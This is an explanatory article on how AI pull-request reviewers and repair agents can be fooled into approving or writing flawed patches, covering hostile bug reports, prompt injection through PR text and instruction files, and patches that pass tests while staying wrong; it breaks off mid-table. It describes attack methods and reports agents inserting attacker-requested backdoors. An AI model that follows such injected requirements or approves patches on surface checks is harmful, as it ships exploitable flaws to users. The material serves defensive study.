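# Attacks on AI-based patch verification and code analysis through crafted inputs

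## How AI systems check a patch and what an attacker can feed them

A patch is a proposed change to a program's code. Most open-source projects keep their code in a shared repository on a hosting service such as GitHub. A contributor proposes a patch by opening a pull request, which contains a title, a description and the diff, a list of the lines to add and remove. Other people review the request, and if they are satisfied, a maintainer (someone with authority over the repository) merges the change into the program that everyone else downloads. Projects review patches to catch ordinary defects and vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that let somebody break a program's security rules.

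Language models now do a good share of the patch review and repair that people used to do. An AI reviewer is a language model, often with tools to search and run code, that approves a patch or requests changes. A repair agent is an AI system that reads a bug report and writes a patch. Both work from material that strangers can write, so an attacker who wants a flaw in the program can supply crafted input, which is code, comments, descriptions, bug reports or data files written to change the system's conclusion.

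### Reading code, running code and judging the result

Static analysis examines code without running it. Compilers do this to produce warnings, and an AI reviewer does it when it reads a diff. In principle this covers every path through the program, but the analyser has to infer what the code would do and can get that wrong. Dynamic analysis runs the program on chosen inputs and observes what happens. Its results are reliable for the inputs tested but establish little about others. Fuzzing is a common form of dynamic analysis in which a tool generates huge numbers of inputs and records those that crash the program.

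Many AI reviewers now both read a patch and run it. In *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the reviewers could execute the submitted code before deciding, and one of them sent web requests to a file server to confirm that it refused the forbidden ones.

A proof of concept (PoC) is an input or script that demonstrates a vulnerability by triggering it. Running a PoC is useful only if there is an oracle, which is a way to tell a good outcome from a bad one. The oracle can be an assertion in a test, a reference program that gives the right answer, or a person looking at the screen. The test harness is the software that runs the tests, collects the results and reports pass or fail.

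Projects automate patch checks with a continuous integration service, which builds and tests each pull request as it arrives. GitHub's service, GitHub Actions, uses a temporary machine, called a runner, to carry out the steps listed in a workflow file in the repository. One of those steps can call an AI agent.

### One patch from report to merge

Take a toy program that holds four labels, of which the public may see three.

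```python
LABELS = ["red", "green", "blue", "PRIVATE"]
PUBLIC = 3   # only the first three may be shown

def show(i):
    return LABELS[i]
```

Python counts from zero, so `show(0)` returns "red" and `show(3)` returns the private label. A user notices this and files a bug report with a one-line script that calls `show(3)`. The script is the PoC. A repair agent, or a volunteer, reads the report and writes a fix:

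```diff
 def show(i):
+    if i >= PUBLIC:
+        raise IndexError("no such label")
     return LABELS[i]
```

The author opens a pull request titled "Refuse private labels in show()" and links the bug report. The AI reviewer reads the diff, the description and perhaps the rest of the file. It approves the patch because the new check is short, is in the right place and addresses the reported bug. Meanwhile, the integration service builds the program, which means compiling it in a language like C but little more than installing and loading it in Python. The harness then replays the PoC by calling `show(3)` again. The oracle, or pass condition, is that the call now ends in an error, and it does. The regression tests, which check that old behaviour still works, call `show(0)`, `show(1)` and `show(2)` and get the three colours back. A maintainer sees the approval and the passing checks and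 merges the patch.

The flaw remains because Python counts negative indexes back from the end of the list, so `show(-1)` returns "PRIVATE". Independent re-testing means checking the patch again with tests, tools, people or machines that do not share the first check's weaknesses. Here, it would have caught the flaw just by trying every whole number from −4 to 4. Nobody in this example acted in bad faith, and every step worked as its designers intended.

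Real repair systems run much the same sequence. *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes crash reports from continuous fuzzing and produces patches without human help. Such systems validate a patch by compiling the patched program, trying to reproduce the vulnerability, and running the functional tests. A patch that passes all three steps is called plausible, but Kim and colleagues stress that it may still be incorrect. Their system patched 31 of 43 vulnerabilities in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The organisers checked submitted patches by hand afterwards because passing the automatic checks was not enough.

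How much an AI approval counts depends on the set-up. Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review*, distinguish interactive assistants, which advise a person who then decides, from autonomous agents, which run inside the continuous integration service and post their own verdicts. Their example of an autonomous agent comes from xbmc, the project behind the Kodi media player. Its workflow file starts Anthropic's Claude Code whenever somebody opens a pull request or marks one ready for review. The prompt instructs the agent to check for bugs, vulnerabilities, slow code, logic errors and style violations, then comment if it finds issues or run the command that approves the pull request if everything looks good.

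### How common this is in 2026

Copilot code review, GitHub's own AI reviewer, accounted for more than one in five code reviews on the site by March 2026, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, and more than 12,000 organisations ran it automatically on every pull request. It posts no comments in 29% of its reviews. GitHub considers this a strength because developers tire of noise, but a maintainer cannot tell from an empty review whether the patch was clean or the tool missed something. GitHub tests the tool internally against known code issues. In live use, it has two measures, which are readers' thumbs-up or thumbs-down on comments and whether authors resolve flagged issues before merging, but neither measure captures flaws that drew no comment.

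Projects can also put a general-purpose agent into their own workflows, as xbmc did. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GitHub code search in September 2026 returned roughly 30,300 workflow files referring to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 to Google's Gemini CLI Action. These counts show how common such integrations have become, but not how many projects are exposed, because some of the files do not start a review or do not run on a stranger's pull request.

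AI systems write many of the patches too. Agents created 17 million pull requests on GitHub in March 2026, according to the podcast AI & I's introduction to an interview with GitHub's chief operating officer. For *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam (2026) collected 248,641 AI-written pull requests with at least one AI review. In about 45,000 cases, one company's product had reviewed another's work, which is 1.6% of the agent-written pull requests she could identify. That share may well grow, because in August 2026 GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests from bots, including its own coding agent.

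It is less clear how often a person also reviews the patch. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) find in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-written pull requests get no review, and that AI agents dominate the reviews that do happen. People who take part are often giving an agent instructions, so a simple count of reviews could overstate human oversight. In contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agent-written pull requests with no review fell from over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for human-written ones. Neither paper's figures measure how carefully anyone read the code, and they probably differ partly because the second paper averages within each repository first to keep the largest projects from dominating the result.

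### Who writes what the checks read

The toy patch went through a few steps, each of which used more input than the two new lines. The table lists the inputs to a typical process. The middle column shows who can usually write each input, though this varies by project.

| Input | Who can write it | Which step reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report: text, logs, stack trace | Anyone with an account; a fuzzer in automated pipelines | Repair agent; AI reviewer, if it follows links |
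| PoC file or script | The reporter, or a fuzzer | Repair agent; PoC replay |
| Changed code, with its comments and names | The patch author | AI reviewer; static analysis; build; all tests |
| Title, description, commit messages | The patch author | AI reviewer; maintainer |
| Author's name and email address | The patch author, who may be able to fake them | AI reviewer, if the service passes them on; maintainer |
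| Replies in the review discussion | The patch author and, on public projects, other users | AI reviewer in later rounds |
| Existing tests and their expected results | Maintainers; the patch author, if the patch edits them | AI reviewer; regression tests |
| New tests and data files | The patch author | AI reviewer; regression tests |
| Build scripts and harness settings | Maintainers; the patch author, if the service uses the submitted copy | Build; test harness |
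| Instruction files for AI agents | Maintainers; the patch author, if the service uses the submitted copy | AI reviewer and repair agent, before they start work |
| Workflow file and reviewer's prompt | Maintainers, provided the service uses the main branch's copy | Integration service; AI reviewer |
| Third-party libraries | Their own maintainers, or whoever has taken over their accounts | Build; all tests; AI reviewer, if it opens them |
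| Web pages that an agent looks up | Whoever runs the site | AI reviewer; repair agent |
| Output of builds, tests and analysis tools | The tools, though the code under test can print text into it | AI reviewer; repair agent; maintainer |

The patch author can write to most of the inputs in these rows. Isbarov and colleagues place the security boundary between the operator's trusted instructions (the system prompt, the workflow file) and untrusted outside content such as titles, descriptions and the code under review. Several inputs don't fit neatly on either side. An instruction file, for example, can be trusted guidance from a maintainer or hostile text that arrived with the patch. In the workflows tested in *GitInject*, the agents loaded the patch's copy as the operator's own.

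The author's identity deserves less trust than it usually gets, because Git, the version-control program underneath GitHub, records whatever name and email address the author typed in. A cryptographic signature can tie a commit (a recorded change) to a key, but most users don't sign their commits. *Attributing Open Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult* measured 50,328 critical open-source projects and found that 95.4% of users had never signed a commit and that an attacker could abuse the contribution process in 85.9% of the projects. It also identified 573,043 email addresses that an attacker could claim in order to take credit for someone else's past contributions.

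The text surrounding a patch is useful in reviewing it. Mitropoulos and colleagues note that titles, descriptions and committer identity help developers decide where to spend limited reviewing time. GitHub has Copilot read linked issues so that it can flag code that looks reasonable alone but does not match what the project asked for. Copilot therefore also reads what a bug reporter wrote, even if the reporter had no part in the patch.

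### Where the attacker stands

An attacker who submits the patch has the widest choice of inputs. Studies usually assume, as Isbarov and colleagues state explicitly, that this attacker is a remote outsider who has no password, no access to the project's secrets and no right to change the main branch, but can open pull requests and post comments. The attacker can add framing (false or slanted claims about the patch that leave its code unchanged) or prompt injection (text that the reviewing model follows as an instruction). They can also work on the code itself, for example by adding a conditional payload, which is harmful code that runs only when a chosen condition holds. In the scenario that Mitropoulos and colleagues study, the attacker finds an old security fix in the project's history and proposes to undo it, which requires no new flaw.

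When an attacker submits only a bug report, the repair agent writes the patch, and the attacker can influence it through the report's description of the problem, its suggested cause and its PoC. This position is weaker in that the attacker cannot choose the exact lines, but the patch arrives under the name of the project's own tool, so a maintainer has less reason to suspect it. If the pipeline replays the reporter's PoC to decide whether the fix worked, the attacker has also chosen the test. In the toy example, a reporter who knew about both `show(3)` and `show(-1)` could have reported only `show(3)`.

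An attacker may instead own a third-party library that a company checks with an AI system before adopting or updating it. The attacker wants the system to judge the library safe to use. There may be no pull request, but the attacker controls the entire repository, including its tests, documentation, build scripts and history, and can prepare all of it in advance. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) lists compromised dependencies among the known routes for backdoors, alongside malicious commits and tampered release packages (downloads that differ from the public source). A trusted insider can combine these routes, as the maintainer behind the 2024 backdoor in the compression tool XZ Utils did.

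### What counts as a false validation

False validation occurs when an AI system accepts a patch that leaves or adds an exploitable flaw. The flaw must be exploitable in the same version of the code that the system accepted.

| | Exploitable flaw present | No exploitable flaw |
|---|---|---|
| **System accepts** | False validation | Correct acceptance |
| **System rejects** | Correct rejection | False alarm |

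The toy patch belongs in the top left corner because the process accepted it and `show(-1)` still reveals the private label. The attack success rate is the number of attempts that end in that corner divided by all attempts. Counting every approval would overstate the rate, because an attacker who keeps revising a patch to get it approved may accidentally fix the flaw, in which case approval is correct.

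Gong and colleagues test the second condition most strictly. After an approval, their evaluator fetches the exact approved version and runs an exploit against it. The attacker's changes to the code may break the original PoC, in which case the evaluator may adapt it. An adapted PoC counts only if it succeeds against the attacker's version and fails against the developers' historical fix. Attempts without a confirmed exploit count as failures, so the reported success rates are more likely to be too low than too high.

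Other studies accept different evidence. Mitropoulos and colleagues build their hostile patches by faithfully reverting known security fixes, so their main evidence that the flaw is back is the old vulnerability record. Isbarov and colleagues count an attack as successful if the manipulated review misses the planted defect. A language model graded the reviews against a written standard, and the researchers then checked every reported verdict themselves. These choices are defensible, but they make percentages from different papers a poor basis for ranking attacks.

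A false alarm is the opposite of a false validation. It wastes the contributor's time, and enough false alarms will lead maintainers to ignore the tool, but it lets no flaw in. A flawed patch can also be an honest mistake. If the system accepts it, the verdict is still a false validation and users are just as exposed, even though there was no attack. Theft of the reviewer's credentials is a separate problem. An AI reviewer inside an integration service typically holds an access token, a temporary password for commenting on the repository and sometimes for changing it. An attacker who steals the token may be able to act in the reviewer's place without influencing its assessment of any code, and protecting the token does not help the reviewer catch bugs.

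### The "hypocrite commits" and human reviewers

Researchers at the University of Minnesota tried this on human reviewers in August 2020. They sent deliberately flawed patches to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, who receive proposed changes by email. In *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, Wu and Lu used the term "hypocrite commits" for small patches whose fix for a minor problem creates a serious one.

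The idea rests on what the paper calls an immature vulnerability, where some but not all of the conditions for a flaw are present. Many flaws need several conditions at once. A use-after-free, for instance, needs code that releases some memory, code that uses it, and an order of events in which the use comes second. A large program may already meet most of these conditions, and a patch of a few lines can supply the missing one. The paper's example is a real patch, made in good faith, that added one line to release a device after an error. The line looked like ordinary tidying, but another function released the same memory again, and the resulting vulnerability stayed in the kernel for five years.

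Wu and Lu concluded that such an attack was practical, but reviewers stopped all four patches in their experiment, including one that was valid by accident, according to the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021). TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* quotes the Linux Foundation's advisory board, which found that developers had "caught, or ignored" every invalid submission and that the review process had worked as intended.

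The Linux news site LWN, quoted in destinyland's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, reported that maintainers accepted none of the three patches with real bugs, "though the reasons for rejection were not always the bugs in question". By the definition above, there was no false validation. But a reviewer who rejects a dangerous patch over its style has not detected the danger, and might approve the next version once the style is fixed. Three patches are also far too few to estimate how often kernel review fails.

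The researchers withdrew the paper. The larger disruption came in April 2021, when another developer at the University of Minnesota posted a poor patch from an experimental analysis tool. Kernel developers took it for a continuation of the experiment. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, posted 190 reversals of the university's earlier patches, and others then had to review its contributions one at a time. The board thanked 85 developers for that work, according to a reader's count in the comments under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021). Most of the suspect patches turned out to be acceptable.

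## What a patch has shown when it passes its tests

The kernel maintainers judged the Minnesota patches by reading them. Automated pipelines rely more on running the code, and it is easy to infer too much from a passing run. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) tested AI-written patches for 112 old security bugs with four checks, which cover most of the checking that pipelines do today.

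| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Build | The patched code compiles | Everything about what the code does |
| PoC replay | The reported input no longer causes the reported crash | Other inputs that reach the same defect |
| Regression suite | Behaviour that already had a test still works | Untested behaviour, usually including the bug itself |
| Comparison with a reference fix | The patch behaves like the developers' own fix on the inputs compared | All other inputs, and any mistake in the reference fix |

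Even the modest claims in the middle column take some care. Some bugs crash a program only some of the time, so Le and colleagues replay each PoC ten times. Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *P2Patch*, record a replay that times out or fails to build as inconclusive, because a broken set-up also produces no crash and would otherwise look like a fix. (A harness that the submitted code can tamper with is a separate problem.)

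Regression tests do little to distinguish good patches from bad ones. When Le and colleagues compared three successive Claude models, the share of patches that passed these tests barely changed, from 97.3% for the oldest model to 94.6% for the other two. This is unsurprising because the tests also passed while the bug was in the project.

The fourth check finds much more. Developers who fix a bug usually add a test for it, and researchers can run that test on somebody else's patch. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares an AI tool's patch with the developers' fix for a bug in PHP's `range()` function. The function crashed when it received a decimal number and an array, because a faulty condition sent the pair to code meant for text. The developers corrected the condition, while the AI patch raised an error just before the crash unless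 both inputs were text. Both patches stopped the crash and passed PHP's existing tests. Only the developers' new test revealed that the AI patch rejects mixtures such as 9.9 and '0', which `range()` should accept. Across 209 bugs, Yu and colleagues found that over 40% of the patches that had passed the PoC and the old tests failed the new ones.

A maintainer with a new bug can't run this check because it requires a reference fix. Researchers have one because they study bugs that are already fixed. A live pipeline doesn't, so it normally stops at the third row of the table.

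### Plausible and correct

A plausible patch has only passed its tests, whereas a correct one makes the program do what it should on every input it might receive. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, point out that plausibility is relative to a particular set of tests, so a patch can be plausible under one suite and fail a larger one. Adding tests can only shrink the set of patches that pass or leave it unchanged, but almost any real program has far too many possible inputs to test them all.

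The following toy function joins words with commas, so that "a", "b" and "c" become "a,b,c". It calculates how much memory the result needs, reserves a buffer of that size and writes the text into it.

```c
char *join(const char **w, int n) {
    size_t len = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        len += strlen(w[i]);         /* forgets the commas */
    char *out = malloc(len + 1);     /* + 1 for the end marker */
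    char *p = out;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        if (i > 0) *p++ = ',';
        p = stpcpy(p, w[i]);
    }
    *p = '\0';
    return out;
}
```

Three one-letter words need six bytes, for three letters, two commas and an end marker, but the function reserves only four. The reporter's PoC joins three words under a sanitizer, a debugging tool that stops the program when it touches memory it should not. The sanitizer reports a write past the end of the buffer. A repair agent that looks only at the crash might make the buffer larger:

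```diff
-    char *out = malloc(len + 1);
+    char *out = malloc(len + 16);
```

The correct patch leaves that line alone and fixes the count:

```diff
-        len += strlen(w[i]);
+        len += strlen(w[i]) + 1;     /* the word and its comma */
```

The corrected count always reserves enough space, with one byte to spare because no comma follows the last word. The table gives the sizes in bytes for one-letter words.

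| Words | Needed | Original | Enlarged buffer | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 17 | 3 |
| 3 (the PoC) | 6 | 4, overflows | 19 | 7 |
| 16 | 32 | 17, overflows | 32 | 33 |
| 17 | 34 | 18, overflows | 33, overflows | 35 |

The enlarged version compiles, survives the PoC and passes any existing test that joins only a few words. Comparing its output with the correct fix's shows no difference up to 16 words. At 17 words it writes one byte out of bounds, and each additional word adds one more.

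Replaying the PoC could not have exposed this, because the agent had written its patch to stop that input. Iranmanesh and colleagues call it the oracle-reuse problem when the same evidence is used first to guide a patch and then to approve it.

In real programs, the mistake can be far from the crash. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language. Its compiler should pack a function call's arguments into an array once there are 15 of them, but a wrong constant made it skip this step in one case. The part of mruby that runs the compiled program then treated an ordinary value as an array and crashed. The developers fixed the compiler, while an AI agent added a type check where the crash occurred, which stopped the PoC from crashing mruby but left other routines open to the same error. If the value happened to be an array, the program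 still continued with the wrong arguments, without crashing.

Shen and colleagues built their benchmark from bugs like this, where the right fix lies outside the functions named in the crash report. The top three agents' patches stopped the original PoC in over 97% of tasks. When tested on several crashing inputs per bug, the patches passed in 75–82% of tasks. They passed in roughly half when the patched program also had to behave properly on harmless inputs. The bugs were chosen to be difficult, so the drop is probably steeper than in everyday use.

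Expert review sometimes reveals differences between patches that automated tests miss. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) compared their own tool with OpenAI's Codex and found no statistically significant difference under PoC replay, the test suite or fuzzer-made variants of the PoC. Experts then compared the two tools' patches for 144 bugs without knowing which tool had written each one. They preferred the new tool's patch for 68 bugs and Codex's for 39, and rated the rest equal.

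### Error rates when nobody is attacking

*Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (Team Atlanta, 2026) gives the most direct count of patches that pass automatic checks but are wrong. The Georgia Tech team tested ten combinations of coding agent and model on 63 crashes from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. Each agent received the code, a crashing input and the crash log. It had up to three attempts and received the error output after each failure. The automatic checks compiled the patch, ran the project's tests and replayed the crash. Team members then read all 630 patches and cross-validated 456.

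Across 34 of the vulnerabilities, 145 patches passed every automatic check but were still wrong. Wrong patches made up about 20% of those that passed for the best configuration and 40% for the worst.

| What was wrong | Patches |
|---|---|
| Changed or broke normal behaviour | 55 |
| Suppressed the symptom and left the root cause | 38 |
| Added a guard that was too weak or incomplete | 28 |
| Relied on a function or type that did not deserve the trust | 15 |
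| Chose the wrong kind of protection | 15 |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 |

The counts add up to more than 145 because a patch can have several faults. The second row includes the mistake in the toy example. Some agents enlarged a buffer when the real fault was an off-by-one error in a calculation. The fourth row includes patches to a program based on the network analyser Wireshark. These patches still used the length given in the packet, which the sender can set to any number.

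The largest group, patches that fix the vulnerability but break a feature, matters least for security. These patches are wrong, but they count as false validations only if an exploitable flaw remains. The rate of false validation in this trial was therefore probably below the 20–40% range, though the categories overlap too much to tell by how much.

Team Atlanta ran each configuration only once, on vulnerabilities that the competition's organisers had planted, with models from February 2026. Newer models may well do better. The competition study *SoK* (2026) tested a 2025 version of Claude Code on the same 63 vulnerabilities and found that 20 of the 53 patches that passed (38%) were wrong. Within a year, Team Atlanta's best configuration had roughly halved that error rate, and letting a model choose among several agents' patches lowered it slightly further.

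People make these mistakes too. *SoK* (2025), a survey of automated repair, cites a finding that about 12% of security patches were defective, with 7% not fully fixing the vulnerability and 5% introducing a new one. This figure comes from different software and a different method, so it can't be used to compare people with machines.

### Harder bugs and unreliable advice

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports much worse results. The study, known as FLAWED ("Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects"), used six recently disclosed vulnerabilities, including ones in Linux and Chrome. Fixing each one required changes in several files, functions or code paths. ChatGPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 together made 6,480 attempts. The researchers excluded 400 in which a model had searched for the published fix, leaving 6,080.

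Of the attempts analysed, 26.0% fixed the vulnerability cleanly. Another 20.1% fixed it but changed unrelated behaviour, for example by rejecting valid inputs. The remaining 53.9% left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both. These are shares of all attempts, whereas Team Atlanta's 20–40% is a share of only the patches that had already passed the automatic checks.

The researchers varied the accuracy of the advice in the prompt. With carefully vetted information about the bug and its fix, 31% of patches were clean, compared with 15% when the information about the cause or the fix was wrong. More than a third of the patches that counted as complete fixes were fragile, because they blocked the known route to a dangerous operation without removing the operation. For a vulnerability in Spring AI, a Java toolkit, both models often escaped certain characters in the user's input (marked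 them to be read as plain text) when they should have replaced the unsafe component that evaluated that input.

1Password says it tried to match a developer's conditions by using default tool settings, limits on cost and advice that might be wrong. It also reports feedback, received after publication, that these constraints may have held the tools back, and says that stronger verification might change the results. The 53.9% is an average over six hard bugs under those conditions, and outcomes varied widely between the bugs. It may not hold for a team that gives its agents more time and better tests.

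The grading was also weak. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post, draws on sections of the paper that the company's summary leaves out. According to the post, the graders were the two models under test, and their grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. The reference fix for the Linux vulnerability contained an off-by-one error that the kernel's developers corrected one commit later. The models repeated that error in 248 patches, and the graders caught it in 24 of them. The researchers had published these weaknesses themselves, which makes the post's charge of disinformation hard to support. But because the graders missed so many of these errors, the true share of flawed patches could be higher than 53.9%, at least for that vulnerability.

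### When nobody can say what the right answer was

The PatchDiff audit covered ordinary bugs. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 plausible patches that three AI tools wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues in Python projects. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their own fix. When the researchers ran every test in each project, 68 of the patches failed.

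PatchDiff uses a language model to write tests that pass with one patch and fail with another. These tests showed that 260 patches, about 30%, behaved differently from the developers' fix on some input. One of these patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library that wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a certain setting was off. The AI patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off, which removed the false error but also let genuinely imaginary coordinates through.

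Two patches can differ without either being wrong. The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. In most of the uncertain cases, the two patches differed on a detail that the bug report did not specify, so the researchers had nothing to judge them against.

This affects the headline estimate that 11% of plausible patches are incorrect. Applying the rate of 22 out of 77 to all 260 patches gives about 74 incorrect ones. Adding the 23 that failed the full test suite without being flagged by PatchDiff brings the total to 97 out of 877, or 11%. That calculation counts none of the uncertain patches as incorrect. Counting all of them would raise the estimate to about 31%. The true figure is probably between the two, but the audit doesn't establish where.

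Tests can also fail correct patches and pass wrong ones. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) rechecked 90 patches to Django, a Python web framework. Seven were correct but had failed a test because it required a detail that wasn't in the issue, such as the name of a helper function. Three had passed every test but were wrong on some input that the tests didn't cover.

Reference fixes can be wrong for years. Iranmanesh and colleagues describe plexus-utils, a Java library whose developers tried in 2016 to stop archives from writing files outside the folder chosen for unpacking. The fix checked that each file's path began with the same characters as the folder's path. If the chosen folder was `target`, files could still end up in a neighbouring folder called `target_old`, because its path begins with the same characters. The developers closed this gap more than nine years later.

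### Why these rates say little about an attack

Patches written in good faith can pass their tests and still be wrong, so an attacker does not have to create this weakness. Wu and colleagues cite a study of two older repair tools in which wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude among the candidates the tools could generate. When Iranmanesh and colleagues had an AI agent attack freshly patched programs, it found another working exploit for the same vulnerability in 41% of runs, after the patch had blocked the original one. That agent was used to improve the patch, but an attacker could use one to run the same search.

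Team Atlanta's 20% is the share of accepted patches that are wrong, not an attacker's chance of success. A defender needs to know the share of wrong patches that are accepted. Suppose a pipeline receives 100 honest patches, 70 right and 30 wrong, and accepts all the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones. Then 15 of the 85 accepted patches (18%) are wrong, but a wrong patch had a 50% chance of being accepted.

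Even the 50% would not apply to an attacker's patches, because it is an average over mistakes that honest authors happened to make. Team Atlanta's 145 wrong patches concerned only 34 of its 63 vulnerabilities, and an attacker can choose to work where checking is weak. Rates shift even between groups of patches written in good faith. Wu and colleagues describe a re-evaluation of nine tools for judging patches, in which several did worse on the output of a repair system that was new to them.

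Patches written in good faith also contain few vulnerabilities of the kind some attackers would submit. In *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?*, Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) looked for new vulnerabilities in AI-written patches for more than 20,000 ordinary GitHub issues. They confirmed 135 in patches from Llama 3.3, an older model, and 12 in the developers' patches for the same issues. On a smaller test set, the newer GPT-5.4 nano introduced 3 and the developers introduced 2. A checker could have an excellent record on patches like these and still be almost untested on vulnerabilities that somebody added on purpose.

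The error rate under attack could also be lower than the honest error rate, because many honest errors are useless to an attacker, who needs a flaw that is exploitable and that a reviewer will overlook. But an open-source project's tests are usually public, so an attacker can run them in private, discard every version that fails and submit one that passes, an advantage that honest error rates don't reflect.

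## Screening bug reports before an AI system writes the fix

An attacker can gain a good deal of control over a patch just by filing a bug report, because the project's repair agent writes the patch and treats the report as a description of the work to do. The attacker usually describes a real bug accurately and adds a false requirement. The agent then fixes the bug and implements the false requirement in the same patch.

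The toy program from earlier still has a bug, since `show(-1)` returns the private label. Suppose a reporter describes this correctly, with a script that reproduces it, and adds that the support team's tools rely on seeing every label, so the fix must keep that possible. No such tools exist. An agent that believes the reporter might write this:

```diff
-def show(i):
-    if i >= PUBLIC:
+def show(i, support=False):
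+    if not support and not 0 <= i < PUBLIC:
         raise IndexError("no such label")
     return LABELS[i]
```

Now `show(-1)` and `show(3)` both end in an error, and the three colours still work. But the patch, none of which the reporter wrote, lets anyone who can set the new `support` option read the private label. Trying every whole number from −4 to 4 would have caught the previous flaw, but it misses this one because that test never turns on `support`.

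*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes a real attempt to manipulate a coding agent through a feature request. The owner of a small game bot for the chat service Discord has the agent implement feature requests, which the bot files as GitHub issues on its users' behalf. One request for a new command also asked that the requester secretly be given a million points. The attempt would work if the agent treated a user's request as a specification.

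### The two conditions for success

Write C for the project's code, p for the agent's patch and C + p for the patched program. The test suite T is a set of pairs (x, y), each an input and its expected output. The attack succeeds when both of these hold:

1. For every pair (x, y) in T, running C + p on x gives y.
2. The attacker can supply some input x\* on which C + p produces y\*, an outcome that breaks the program's security rules.

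In the toy example, x\* is `show(3, support=True)` and y\* is "PRIVATE". The conditions are compatible as long as no test runs x\* or checks for the harm it does. *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the attacker's task as a constrained optimisation. The attacker can vary only the report's text, and seeks the report whose patch comes closest to producing y\* on x\* while still satisfying condition 1.

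Condition 2 requires the program to reach the dangerous code. Chen and colleagues found that earlier attack methods often got an agent to write a dangerous function that nothing called, so it did no harm. Their own method picks a place in the existing code to call the function from. Without that step, the share of patches with a reachable flaw fell from 77% to 1% in one configuration. A reviewer should therefore closely check any line where existing code starts calling a new helper.

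Fixing the real bug helps with condition 1, because any tests for that bug now pass. It also helps conceal the attack, because the patch has a legitimate purpose. A maintainer who runs the reporter's script sees a real bug, and a reviewer who checks whether the patch fixes it finds that it does.

The agent's fix rate is not much help in detecting hostile reports either. In one of Chen and colleagues' set-ups, the agent fixed 48% of the bugs whether it worked from the original reports or the hostile ones. Two older attack methods, which garbled the description of the bug, cut that to 34% and 21%.

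### How often agents comply

Published success rates vary widely, largely because researchers count different things. In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, Przymus, Happe and Cito (2026) used a small open model to write 51 hostile reports for private copies of five Python projects, including Django and the web library Requests. They gave the reports to SWE-agent, a repair agent running on Claude Sonnet 4. Two security experts examined each patch and found that 46 (90%) did what the attacker wanted.

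That 90% includes 13 reports meant only to waste time, for instance by having the agent add a file with the digits of π spelled out in English, and all 13 worked. Of the 38 reports that aimed at a security flaw, 33 (87%) worked. Only 24 of the 38 produced patches with no new test failures, so at most 63% both worked and caused no new failures.

The weakest reports by this measure were 14 that described no real bug and asked the agent to undo an old security fix. The agent did so for 13, but seven of the 14 patches clearly failed the tests.

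Chen and colleagues started from real reports in SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bug-fixing tasks. Their system, SWExploit, keeps most of the original text and adds a false error trace, a false requirement and a misleading reproduction script. It then revises the report up to ten times in response to the agent's patches. The researchers tested 12 combinations of agent and model. In their headline result, 91% of the patches that fixed the bug and passed the tests also contained the flaw.

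The 0.91 came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which fixed only 11% of the bugs in that set-up, so about 10% of the hostile reports (0.91 × 11%) led to a patch that passed the tests and contained the flaw. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 had a lower figure, 0.87, but more of the hostile reports succeeded against it, about 39%, because it fixed 45% of the bugs.

These rates also rest on static analysis, which required a scanner to flag the dangerous function and other code to call it. When the researchers ran trigger inputs against the correct patches, they confirmed an exploit in 10% to 73% of them, depending on the combination. For SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, they confirmed one in 45% of the correct patches, or about 20% of all reports. The true rates may be higher because the researchers tried only a limited set of inputs.

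Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, built a larger and stricter test called SWEADV. It pairs 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with five kinds of flaw, making 750 hostile reports:

- running an attacker's command
- loading untrusted data as program objects
- writing files to a path the attacker chooses
- using up the machine's resources
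- protecting secrets with a weak hash function

Every agent receives the same text. An attempt counts only if the patch passes the tests, contains the flaw and calls it. The researchers also ran patches in containers to confirm that a trigger input set off the behaviour.

| Model | Bugs fixed, original reports | Bugs fixed, hostile reports | Attack success | Share of test-passing patches with the flaw |
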